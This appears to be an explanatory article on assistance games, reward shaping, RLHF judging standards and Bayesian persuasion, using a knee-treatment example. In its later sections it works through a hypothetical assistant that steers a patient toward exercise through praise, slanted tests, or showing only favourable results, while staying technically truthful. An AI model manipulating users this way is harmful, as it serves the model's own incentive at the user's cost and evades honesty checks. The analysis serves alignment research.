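# Informing a person's beliefs and altering their terminal preferences in assistance games

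## Assistance games and the two ways an assistant can change a request

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and an AI assistant both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what those preferences are. The assistant has to learn them from what she says and does. AI safety researchers adopted the model because the older approach, in which an engineer writes down an objective and the machine optimises it, can go wrong when the objective leaves out something people care about.

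In the model, the person's requests are evidence of what she values. But an assistant can also change her requests, in two ways. It can inform her by telling her something she did not know, so that she sees a different option would serve her better. This changes her beliefs about the facts but not her terminal preferences, which are what she values for its own sake. Or it can alter her terminal preferences, so that she judges the same facts by a new standard. Most people would welcome the first kind of change and feel uneasy about the second, but the difference is hard to define mathematically, and it is harder to build an assistant that respects it.

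### The game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote down the version that later work builds on. It has two players, a person and an assistant (they say "human" and "robot"), and these parts:

- a set S of world states, and a set of actions for each player;
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions;
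- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which turns a state and a pair of actions into a number, and in which θ, the reward parameter, fixes what the person values;
- a prior P₀, which gives the probability of each starting state together with each possible θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. The person sees θ, while the assistant knows P₀ but not θ. At every step, both players see the current state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies (rules that map a player's observations to an action) that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. Because the players share a reward, the assistant gains by learning θ and the person gains by teaching it, without a separate reward for learning or teaching.

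The original name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a person's behaviour and infers the reward she is pursuing. A naive program that observed her fetching coffee every morning would adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the assistant's goal is always to maximise her reward, so it brings her the coffee instead. She also knows that the assistant is observing her, which changes what it can infer from her behaviour.

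In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1, and the robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely. She makes two items, then the robot makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Suppose she makes two staples when θ is below a third, two paperclips when it is above two thirds, and one of each in between. If she makes two staples, the robot can conclude that θ is below a third. Its average estimate of θ is then one sixth, and it makes ninety staples because at that value they are worth 75, compared with 50 for the even mix and 15 for ninety paperclips.

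She can do better by considering what the robot will infer from her choice. If θ = 0.49, for example, and she considered only her own items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would then make ninety staples, worth 45.9 to her. Making one of each instead loses her 0.02 but leads the robot to make fifty of each, worth 50, a gain of 4.1. In the optimal play she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, the range where 51 of both items are worth more to her than 92 of either.

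A person's behaviour can leave her goal unclear even when she is cooperating. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) studies a person and a robot stacking blocks into one of two shapes. At one point, the first shape needs a block at the side, while the second is equally well served by a block at the side or on top. The person wants the first shape and places a block at the side. A robot that assumes she acts as if she were alone raises its belief in the first shape from b to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it assumes she is. If b was below one third, the new belief is still below one half, and the robot will finish the wrong shape whatever she does. In this model, a robot that interprets her moves as chosen to inform it avoids the problem. The problem arises even though her goal never changes and she knows it perfectly.

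Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, summarise the thinking behind assistance games in three principles taken from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Influence is a problem for the third principle, because an assistant that can shape what a person does can also shape its own evidence about what they prefer.

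### A reward parameter that play cannot touch

In the standard assistance game, the assistant can neither alter the person's preferences nor inform her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call θ static, and under the transition rule the players' actions change the state of the world but not θ. The person sees the whole state and knows θ from the start, so the assistant has nothing to tell her. Later games make informing possible by letting each player see only part of the state.

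*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of preference-based methods, accepts static preferences as a reasonable assumption for short interactions and objects to it mainly for assistants that serve a person over a long time. Hadfield-Menell has conceded that the assumptions that θ is fixed and that the person knows it from the start are questionable. In an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk research, he said it depends on what θ stands for. If θ is something like a person's welfare in the moral philosopher's sense, it may well stay fixed, but it is doubtful that she knows it at the start, and its link to her behaviour could be very complicated. If θ is closer to how she feels from day to day, she can be expected to act on it, but it plainly changes. Neither reading comfortably supports both assumptions. Flattery or pressure can change θ itself on the day-to-day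 reading, but on the welfare reading it can only lead her to act against θ.

Of the two assumptions, researchers first relaxed the one about the person's knowledge. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models someone who is still learning what she likes. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round the person names a machine, the assistant pulls that one or another, and only she sees the payout. Her requests change as she learns, but θ, which is drawn at random once at the start, stays fixed. An assistant that mistakes her early requests for settled preferences can do lasting harm. For example, Chan and colleagues proved that if she always names the machine that has paid best so far, and the assistant always pulls the one she has named most often, the pair can settle permanently on an inferior machine. The assistant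 can prevent this by pulling every machine occasionally, at a decreasing rate, provided she names the machine that looks best so far more often than any other.

The assumption that play cannot affect θ has lasted longer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the person's preference change from round to round, but never in response to anything the assistant has done. "Nature", game theorists' term for whatever determines the things no player controls, fixes the whole sequence θ⁽¹⁾, …, θ⁽ᵀ⁾ before the first move. In each of the T rounds, the person sees that round's preference and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive a reward.

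Ananthakrishnan and colleagues need the sequence of preferences to be fixed beforehand because their guarantee is lost if nature can choose each preference after watching the play so far. They measure success by regret, the gap between what the pair earned and what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. With a fixed sequence, their algorithms bring the average gap per round down to zero, measured against a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of that best score. They prove that no efficient algorithm can beat this fraction under a standard assumption about computational hardness. To see what changes when nature can react, suppose there are three possible preferences, the person can send two signals, and the reward is 1 whenever the assistant names the right preference. In hindsight, policies that reserve the signals for the two most common preferences succeed in at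 least two thirds of the rounds. During play, however, nature can always choose a preference that the pair will convey with probability at most one half, so the pair falls short of those policies by an average of at least a sixth of a point per round, however long it plays.

The result shows that the guarantee depends on ruling out preferences that respond to the assistant. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a person whose tastes shift because of what her assistant said last week. But the result doesn't show that assistance is hopeless without this restriction, because the proof relies on nature picking preferences to thwart the players. A friendly assistant that nudges someone's tastes doesn't do that. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops the restriction and uses a decision model in which the reward function can change and the assistant can influence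 the change.

### One request, two causes

Comparing the two kinds of change requires two pieces of standard theory and a person who is unsure of the facts.

Expected utility theory says how to choose under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

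EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

A rational person picks the act with the highest expected utility. Benavoli and colleagues call the probabilities in that calculation belief and the utilities taste. A request depends on both but does not show either.

Bayes' rule says how belief should move when evidence arrives. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) recommends for medical tests, the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is

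P(H given E) = P(H) · P(E given H) / [P(H) · P(E given H) + P(not H) · P(E given not H)].

Suppose a person with a damaged knee must choose between surgery and a course of exercise, and her assistant will arrange whichever she asks for. Surgery is worth 6 to her whatever happens. Exercise is worth 10 if the knee can heal by itself and 0 if it cannot. On her evidence, she believes the chance that it can heal is 0.5, and her belief is calibrated, meaning that about half the people with her evidence have a knee that can heal. Exercise therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while surgery has 6, so she asks for surgery.

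In the first version of the story, the assistant gets her a proper test. It comes out well for 70 per cent of knees that can heal and for 30 per cent of those that cannot. Hers comes out well. Bayes' rule gives 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7, exercise is now worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, and she asks for exercise. (A bad result would have lowered the chance to 0.3 and exercise to 3, and she would have kept to surgery with better reason than before.)

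In the second version there is no test. For weeks the assistant praises her whenever she exercises, admires her discipline, and compares her to athletes. She learns nothing about her knee, but she comes to value exercise for its own sake, which adds 2 to its worth. Exercise is now worth 12 if the knee heals and 2 if it doesn't. She still puts the chance of healing at 0.5, so the average is 7, and she again asks for exercise.

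| | At first | After the test | After the praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the knee can heal | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Worth of exercise if it can / cannot | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 12 / 2 |
| Expected utility of exercise | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Expected utility of surgery | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Her request | surgery | exercise | exercise |
| Exercise minus surgery, by her original preferences | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Both cases end in the same request, with the same margin of 7 to 6. The causes differ (first two rows), and so does the value of the change to her (last row). Judged by her original preferences and the best available odds, the test moved her to an option that is better by 1, while the praise moved her to one that is worse by 1. The figure for the test depends on the test being sound. If the assistant had invented the result, the true chance would still be 0.5, and she would have lost 1 by her own preferences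 even though they had not changed. The figure for the praise depends on which of her preferences one uses. By her new preferences she is better off by 1, and she might say so with conviction.

After the praise, she still ranks the outcomes in the same order: exercise that works, then surgery, then exercise that fails. But the praise changed how much she cares about each, and that is enough to change a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with a walker whose choice about taking an umbrella changes even though the chance of rain and the ranking of outcomes stay the same. The effect of the praise is more than a new scale for the same preferences, because adding 2 only to the exercise outcomes changes a choice, while adding 2 to every outcome, including surgery, would not.

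An observer who knew her beliefs could tell whether her beliefs or her preferences had changed, but the assistant sees only her behaviour. Suppose it considers two explanations for the new request: she now thinks the knee more likely to heal, or she now values exercise more. She would be certain to ask for exercise under either explanation, so by Bayes' rule the request does not change the odds between them. Learning how strongly she prefers exercise would not help either, because the margin is 1 in both cases.

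The assistant could check its own record, but a record of praise is only weak evidence that it changed her preferences. If the assistant knows a lot about knees, she may take its praise as evidence that exercise works, and an enthusiastic report of a test result may leave her fonder of exercise as well as better informed. The standard game assumes that θ is static, so an assistant built on it can't consider the possibility that its praise changed her preferences. It must conclude that her beliefs changed or that she had valued exercise all along. An assistant that learns only from requests hears "surgery" and later "exercise" whether it changed her beliefs or her preferences, so those requests can't show which it did.

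## Instrumental and terminal preferences

In the knee example, the person's preference for exercise over surgery is instrumental. She prefers whichever treatment she expects to turn out better, so her preference depends on the odds. Her preference for healing through exercise over having surgery is terminal, at least within the example, because it compares two outcomes and doesn't depend on the odds.

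Let p be the probability she assigns to the knee being able to heal. Exercise is worth 10 to her if it can heal and 0 if it can't, so its expected value is 10p. Surgery is worth 6, so she prefers exercise whenever p is above 0.6. The values 10, 0 and 6 are her terminal preferences. In general, an instrumental preference ranks acts by their expected utility, and a terminal preference is part of the utility function U. New evidence can reorder the acts by changing the probabilities, without changing U. The medical test raised p above 0.6, while the praise lowered the threshold to 0.4 without changing p.

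### The correction test

The definition suggests a way to classify a want: would it go if someone corrected the belief behind it?

Most preferences for money are instrumental. Someone who learns that the central bank has withdrawn a banknote stops wanting it, unless she is a collector or a miser. Preferences between goods generally depend on what a person wants them for. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, whether a person prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants warmth, a shelter or a sculpture. The preference for surgery is also instrumental. Once the person with the bad knee learns that her chance of healing is 0.7, she stops asking for surgery, but she still wants her knee to work.

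A habit that has outlived its reason is harder to classify. Suppose a woman boils her tap water because the supply was unsafe when she was young. She knows it has been clean for years, but she still boils it. She has no false belief to correct, so the test seems to make boiling a terminal preference, though she doesn't care about it. Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) offers a better explanation, which is that a habit saves the effort of deciding again. It models a shopper who keeps returning to one seller and only occasionally compares prices. If a search costs C, the item costs p, and the usual seller's price drifts up by a fraction δ with each purchase, she does best to search about once every √(2C/δp) purchases. With a search cost of 5, a price of 10 and a drift of 1 per cent, that is once in ten. Between searches she looks loyal to the seller, but she is only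 saving effort. The woman who boils her water may likewise believe that the matter isn't worth reconsidering. If she stops when someone points out how much time it takes, her preference for boiling was instrumental.

Loyalty to a friend shows that the relevant belief needn't be about consequences. A woman is driving across the country to help a friend move house. If she learns that he will never return the favour, she still goes, so she wasn't doing it for repayment. But she may well turn back if she learns that he has been spreading lies about her for years. Her terminal preference was to stand by her friends, and it applied to him only because she believed he was one.

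*Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) defines a preference as derived if other preferences, together with beliefs, ground and justify it, and as fundamental if none do. For example, a person who is indifferent between two lottery tickets wants the left one as soon as she learns that it has the winning number, which is a fact about the ticket and not something the ticket brings about. Strohmaier and Messerli also discuss preferences that are both derived and fundamental. A citizen may prefer democracy partly because she thinks it reduces corruption and partly for its own sake. If she lost that belief, her preference might weaken but would survive.

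The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that any preference would survive every correction to a person's beliefs. He argues that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a chain of reasons for wanting things must end somewhere, because a finite mind can't hold an endless chain and a circular one justifies nothing. If they are right, everyone has some terminal preferences, but their argument doesn't show which ones. Testing whether a preference survives correction isn't infallible either, because news can also change what a person cares about, as a bereavement may.

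### Preferences that depend on attention

Economists usually assume that people never change their fundamental preferences over fully described outcomes, only their derived preferences over actions. In *Where do preferences come from*, Dietrich and List (2012) object that this leaves the origin of the fundamental preferences unexplained. They propose that a person ranks things by the properties that matter to her at the time, which make up her motivational state M. A fixed ranking of combinations of properties, called the weighing relation, then determines her preferences. In state M, she prefers x to y if x's properties in M rank above y's.

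Their example is a choice of cakes. Suppose her weighing relation ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither. She is offered a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy one that isn't sweet. She takes the healthy one if she has both properties or only health in mind, and the sweet one if she has only sweetness in mind. She knows the same facts about both cakes throughout, and her weighing relation never changes.

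An assistant could therefore change her request without informing her of anything new, by talking about the icing and not mentioning health. Whether this would alter her terminal preferences depends on what counts as a terminal preference. Her ranking of the cakes would change, but Dietrich and List note that one could also treat the weighing relation as her real preference, in which case only her perception of the cakes would change. They leave it to psychology to decide between these readings.

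Dietrich and List argue that modest assumptions make the theory testable. For example, if at most three properties can matter to a person at once, that person can sort the options into no more than eight ranks. Without such assumptions, the theory might seem able to explain any choice, since one could always posit a motivational state to fit it.

The main objection to Dietrich and List's theory is that its weighing relation is fixed. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine a student, Paris, whose weighing relation ranks any combination that includes "lots of mathematics" below having no relevant properties at all. She is choosing between physics, which involves a lot of mathematics, and medicine, which involves none and has a great professor. Whichever properties she attends to, she can never strictly prefer physics, so the theory can't account for her becoming a keen mathematician, as some students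 do. Strohmaier and Messerli add that the weighing relation is itself a kind of preference. If so, the changes that Dietrich and List describe are changes in derived preferences, and the theory doesn't explain how fundamental ones change.

### Fixed tastes

Stigler and Becker go further and propose treating all tastes as fixed and much the same in everyone. They explain apparent changes of taste as changes in prices, incomes, skills or information. On their account, people value what they produce from goods, time and skill, such as health, prestige or the appreciation of music, rather than the goods themselves. Each of these has a price, which is the person's cost of producing one more unit.

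A person may like good music more the more she hears. If a novice gets one unit of appreciation from an hour's listening and an experienced listener gets three, a unit takes the novice sixty minutes and the experienced listener twenty. The experienced listener consumes more appreciation because each unit takes her less time, with no change in taste. Heroin works the other way in this model, because each dose reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so every later unit of euphoria takes more heroin. If she won't give up much euphoria as the heroin needed for each unit rises, she uses more and more heroin while enjoying less and less euphoria.

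Stigler and Becker treat advertising in the same way. Suppose a coat costs 120 and a buyer thinks it will bring her four units of prestige, at 30 each. An advertisement convinces her that it will bring six, at 20 each, and she buys it. Her taste for prestige hasn't changed. They say that her new belief may be false.

Their approach makes a difference to the knee example. Suppose the person had always valued admiration, and the praise meant that exercise now gave her some, worth 2. Her terminal preferences would then be unchanged, and by those preferences exercise would be better than surgery by 1, whereas it was worse by 1 when the praise changed what she valued. The correction test can help distinguish the two cases. If she loses interest in exercise once she learns that the assistant will stop praising her, she wanted the admiration, but if she still asks for exercise, she has probably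 come to value it for itself.

Stigler and Becker concede that no direct proof of their thesis is possible, and they defend it by its usefulness. Strohmaier and Messerli accept that models with fixed tastes can fit the behaviour, but deny that this shows that tastes are fixed. Heroin acts on the brain, so if preferences are brain states, it would be surprising if the drug changed none of them. The models also need extra assumptions, such as a stock of euphoria capital, which may be as arbitrary as the changes of taste they replace. Dietrich and List add that if every change of preference came from new information, a person would have had to assign some probability beforehand to every outcome that later changed her preferences. She would also have no reason to restrict her own future choices. Yet a man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he expects to want the wine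 once he is inside.

Strohmaier and Messerli still think the approach is useful because it discourages explaining any puzzling behaviour by positing a new taste. That may be enough for economists who want to predict sales, but it isn't enough for judging an assistant's influence. If lies and heroin both leave tastes unchanged, an influence isn't acceptable just because it leaves someone's tastes unchanged.

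### What behaviour leaves open

Strohmaier and Messerli describe two kinds of believer, both of whom think God commands them to do good. Some want to obey God because they want to do good, while others want to do good because they want to obey God. Both act alike as long as they hold this belief. If they lost it, the first group would keep trying to do good and the second would keep trying to obey God, so an observer can tell them apart only by seeing the belief change.

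Hunger raises a similar problem. A person wants food only when she is hungry. One reward function gives a point at each mealtime if she is hungry and gets food, or if she is full and gets none. Another takes away a point whenever a mealtime leaves her hungry. If meals take a little effort to prepare, the best policy under both is to serve food exactly when she is hungry. Under the first function, her preferences appear to reverse several times a day, whereas under the second she has a fixed dislike of hunger and food is a means of ending it. If an assistant takes her for a long walk before lunch and she then asks for food, the assistant has changed her preferences on the first description but only her circumstances on the second.

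Although the reward parameter in the standard assistance game is static, the reward can therefore still depend on what the assistant has done. A fixed reward function can include conditions such as "when she is hungry", and also "when the assistant has praised her, exercise is worth 2 more". In the knee example, an assistant maximising that function would praise her, because exercise after praise is worth 7 and the best option without praise is worth 6.

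Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how far one can rearrange a reward without changing the best policy. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a game like the assistance game but with a single player. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. Then to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a, add

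F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The best policy stays the same. Each time the player enters a state she gains its potential, and when she leaves she pays it back. Over a whole game the additions come to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, whatever she does, so they can't favour one policy over another.

For example, suppose a person can be broke, have money, or be on holiday, and the game ends when she goes on holiday. When broke, she can work or idle. When she has money, she can spend it on the holiday or keep it. She values the holiday at 10 points and everything else at 0. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 for having money and 0 for the other two states.

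| Step | Original reward | Added reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work: broke to money | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Spend: money to holiday | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Keep: money to money | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |
| Idle: broke to broke | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Working and then spending the money earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 under the new one. Working and then keeping the money forever earns 0 under the original reward. Under the new one it earns 9 at first and then loses 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the total is also 0. The new reward function rewards her for getting money and not for the holiday, but she behaves in exactly the same way.

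Even the correction test fails here. If she learned that money could no longer buy a holiday, working would be worth no more than idling under either reward, so her behaviour alone can't show whether she values the money or the holiday for itself.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best behavior in every environment. If a player gets a bonus for approaching a goal and loses nothing for moving away, she may do best to go back and forth forever. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to additions of the wrong kind. The praise in the knee example was also of this kind, and it changed the patient's choice because it added 2 to exercise and never took it back. If she had come to enjoy starting the exercises but felt worse by the same amount on finishing them, she would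 still have chosen surgery.

### Changing the answer without changing the reward

When an assistant learns from people's comparisons, those people often judge short fragments of behaviour, and the two money rewards can give the same fragment different scores. Suppose the fragment is "she works and gets the money". A judge who adds up the rewards within it gets 0 under the original reward and 9 under the new one. A judge who uses regret, meaning how far each step falls short of the best available step, gets 0 under both. A learning program must therefore account for which standard its judges use.

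In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to change the standard people use to compare behaviour without changing the reward they apply it to. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI system on people's comparisons of its behaviour. Participants learned to drive a vehicle round a grid for points and then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers had taught them the scoring beforehand, and so knew what reward participants were meant to have in mind.

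There were three interventions. Some participants saw each route's total or its regret next to it. Others were trained to judge by one of the two. The rest were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for totals or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret, instead of "Which path do you prefer?" The table gives the size of each intervention group and its control group, and whether answers moved towards the intended standard.

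| Intervention | Intended standard | People | Shift in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figure | total | 39 / 42 | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Showing the figure | regret | 43 / 42 | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | total | 10 / 10 | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | regret | 10 / 10 | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new game | total | 10 / 10 | yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new game | regret | 10 / 10 | none |
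| Rewording the question | total | 9 / 9 | yes (p < 0.05) |
| Rewording the question | regret | 9 / 9 | slight, not significant |

The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. They also tried rewording the question in a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, with ten people in each group. They meant the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people judge a route by how much it improved their expected score. It didn't move people significantly towards that standard, but it did move them significantly towards regret. Moving people towards the intended standard also didn't always help the program that learned from them. In the same game, training people to use totals led to a worse estimate of the reward than no training.

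Each group had only nine or ten people, except where the researchers displayed the figures, and the reward was a scoring rule for a game, so the results may not carry over to choices about health or money. The interventions also differ, since showing a route's regret gives the judge information, while rewording the question asks her something slightly different. But they show that what people say they want can change when neither the facts nor the reward has changed. An assistant that ignores how it asked may mistake a new answer for a new preference. In the new game, people with no special training already followed regret more closely than people trained to use totals followed totals, and the two money rewards can't be told apart by regret.

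## Bayesian persuasion as a model of shaping beliefs

An assistant can also change a person's request by choosing which facts she learns. In the knee example, the assistant arranged a proper test and passed on the result. If it had something to gain from her choice, it could steer her by picking a test that served its own interest, even if it reported the result truthfully.

In the economic model of Bayesian persuasion, a sender decides what a receiver will find out, and the receiver draws the correct conclusions and acts on them. Kamenica and Gentzkow set out the model in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), where they distinguish two ways of getting someone to do something: incentives, which change what she gains by doing it, and persuasion, which changes her beliefs. Their sender can't affect the receiver's payoffs, so it can inform her but can't alter her terminal preferences.

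### The prosecutor and the judge

The sender and receiver share a prior belief μ₀ about an unknown state of the world ω. The sender chooses a signal, a rule π(s | ω) that sets the probability of each message s in each state. The receiver knows π. She sees the message, updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and takes the action that maximizes her expected utility, breaking ties in the sender's favor. The sender cannot change or hide the message once it is drawn.

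In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor gets a payoff of 1 if the judge convicts and 0 if she acquits, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that chance at 0.3. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness, and the law requires him to report everything he finds.

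Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If an investigation reveals the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the investigation incriminates 30 of each. An incriminated defendant is then guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 per cent of the time. She does so knowing that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

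The investigation doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. She correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent people, so she is right in 70 of 100 cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. But she now wrongly convicts 30 innocent people instead of wrongly acquitting 30 guilty ones.

### Which beliefs a signal can produce

Bayes' rule puts one limit on the sender: the receiver's possible beliefs after the message must average out to her prior. If τ(μ) is the probability that she ends up with belief μ, then

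Σ τ(μ) · μ = μ₀.

Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of beliefs and probabilities Bayes plausible if the beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average to the prior. The judge's belief ends up at 0 with probability 0.4 and at 0.5 with probability 0.6, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that some signal exists to produce each Bayes-plausible set, so the sender can choose the beliefs first and then work out the signal.

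To find the best choice, plot the sender's expected payoff v̂(μ) against the receiver's belief μ, given that she acts on that belief. The prosecutor's graph is 0 up to a belief of 0.5 and 1 from there on. A signal that leads to two beliefs earns the sender an average of two points on the graph, and that average lies on the straight line between them, directly above the prior. The best signal reaches the highest such point:

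V(μ) = sup { z : (μ, z) is in the convex hull of the graph of v̂ }.

The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of points on the graph, and sup means the highest value. V, the concave closure of v̂, has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. The sender gains from persuasion exactly when the string is above the graph at the prior. In the prosecutor example, the string runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6.

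The shape of the graph therefore determines how much the sender reveals. If v̂ is convex (bowl-shaped), the string touches the graph only at the ends, and full disclosure is best. If v̂ is concave (dome-shaped), the string lies along the graph, and the sender can't do better than revealing nothing.

### An assistant that gains from exercise

The person with the bad knee starts with a belief of 0.5 and chooses exercise once her belief reaches 0.6. Suppose the assistant gets 1 when she chooses exercise and 0 when she chooses surgery, whatever happens to the knee. The graph of its payoff against her belief is 0 below 0.6 and 1 from there on. The string runs from (0, 0) to (0.6, 1), so its height at 0.5 is 0.5/0.6, or five sixths.

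The best signal is a test that comes out favourable for every knee that can heal and for two thirds of those that can't. Of 600 people like her, 300 have a knee that can heal, and all of them get a favourable result, as do 200 of the other 300. Among the 500 with a favourable result, 300 have a knee that can heal, so her belief of 0.6 is calibrated. At that belief exercise and surgery tie at 6, and she asks for exercise. A test that comes out favourable for 65 per cent of the knees that can't heal would break the tie, because it raises her belief to 0.606 and she then strictly prefers exercise. The remaining 100 people learn that their knee can't heal, and they choose surgery.

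Her expected payoff is 6 either way, the same as with no information. Compared with surgery, the 300 people whose knees heal gain 4 each and the 200 who exercise in vain lose 6 each, so the gains and losses both total 1,200.

| What the assistant arranges | How often she asks for exercise | Her belief after a good result | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | never | – | 6 |
| The test from the first section | 1 in 2 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
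| The persuasive test | 5 in 6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| A test that settles the question | 1 in 2 | 1 | 8 |

The assistant's conduct would pass an ordinary check for honesty, because its report is true, her belief is calibrated, and her terminal preferences haven't changed. A true report whose origin she understands can't leave her worse off on average, since she could always ignore it and have surgery. But these conditions don't guarantee that the influence serves her. Full information would have been worth 2 to her, and she gets none of that value.

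Kamenica and Gentzkow found the same pattern in selling. A firm's best product trial divides customers into those who are sure the product isn't for them and those who are only just willing to buy. The firm keeps all the gain from the information.

### An assistant that shares her payoff

Now suppose the assistant and the person receive the same payoff, as in an assistance game. At belief p she chooses the better option, so both expect the larger of 6 and 10p. This payoff stays at 6 until p = 0.6 and then rises to 10 at p = 1, so it is convex in p. Full disclosure is therefore best. At the prior of 0.5 it gives an expected payoff of 8, the height of the line from (0, 6) to (1, 10).

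This holds whatever the numbers are, because the expected payoff of any one option is a linear function of her belief, and the maximum of several linear functions is always convex. If the assistant only supplies information, nothing is lost by supplying it, and she reasons by Bayes' rule, then an assistant that shares her payoff can't do better than to tell her everything. When those conditions fail, a well-meaning assistant may have reasons to withhold information.

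Many real assistants might fall between the two cases. Suppose the assistant gets her payoff, plus a bonus b whenever she chooses exercise. Its expected payoff is 8 + b/2 under full disclosure and 6 + 5b/6 under the persuasive test, so it prefers full disclosure when b is below 6. Even with a bonus of 5, which is half of the most she can get herself, the assistant tells her everything. Once b exceeds 6, it switches to the persuasive test, and her expected payoff drops abruptly from 8 to 6. An assistant's openness is therefore weak evidence that its goals are close to hers.

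Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a lobbyist has a similar threshold. A politician wants to set the policy at the social optimum ω. The lobbyist wants it at αω + (1 − α)ω*, where ω* is an extreme position and α is the weight on the optimum. The lobbyist does best to pay for a study that fully reveals ω if α is above one half, and for no study if α is below one half. This choice doesn't depend on how extreme ω* is, because the lobbyist's average loss from ω* is the same whichever study it pays for.

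### Hidden tests

The assumption that the sender must report the result is strong. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend it with cases where rules enforce it. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the United States Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and the major medical journals require researchers to register a randomised trial before enrolling anyone. They also prove that a sender who can commit in this way gains at least as much as with any other form of communication.

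The protection against loss of someone talking to an AI assistant depends on knowing its reporting rule, which she usually can't look up the way a doctor can look up a registered trial. Suppose she thinks every favourable result comes from the 70/30 test in the first section, but the assistant uses a test that comes out favourable for every knee. The result is genuine but gives her no information, and she loses 1 by acting on it, just as she would with an invented result.

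Selecting which results to show doesn't necessarily weaken the assistant's influence, even if she understands that it may be doing so. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a sender who runs tests in private and shows only the results it likes. The sender can't forge results, and the receiver doesn't know how many tests it was able to run. Arieli and Stewart prove that the sender can do as well as a fully committed one if it can always run at least one test and the receiver has some reasonable response that the sender likes no better than any response it hopes to bring about.

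Their construction also works for the knee. Suppose that after each test there is an even chance the assistant can run another. It uses a test that always comes out favourable if her knee can heal and does so half the time if it can't. It repeats the test as often as possible and shows her one favourable result if it has any. If her knee can't heal, the chance that every test comes out unfavourable is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which is one third, so she sees a favourable result two times in three, as with the persuasive test. If she took that result at face value, her belief that her knee can heal would rise to 0.67. She allows for tests she may not have seen, settles on 0.6, and asks for exercise. Her expected payoff is 6 again.

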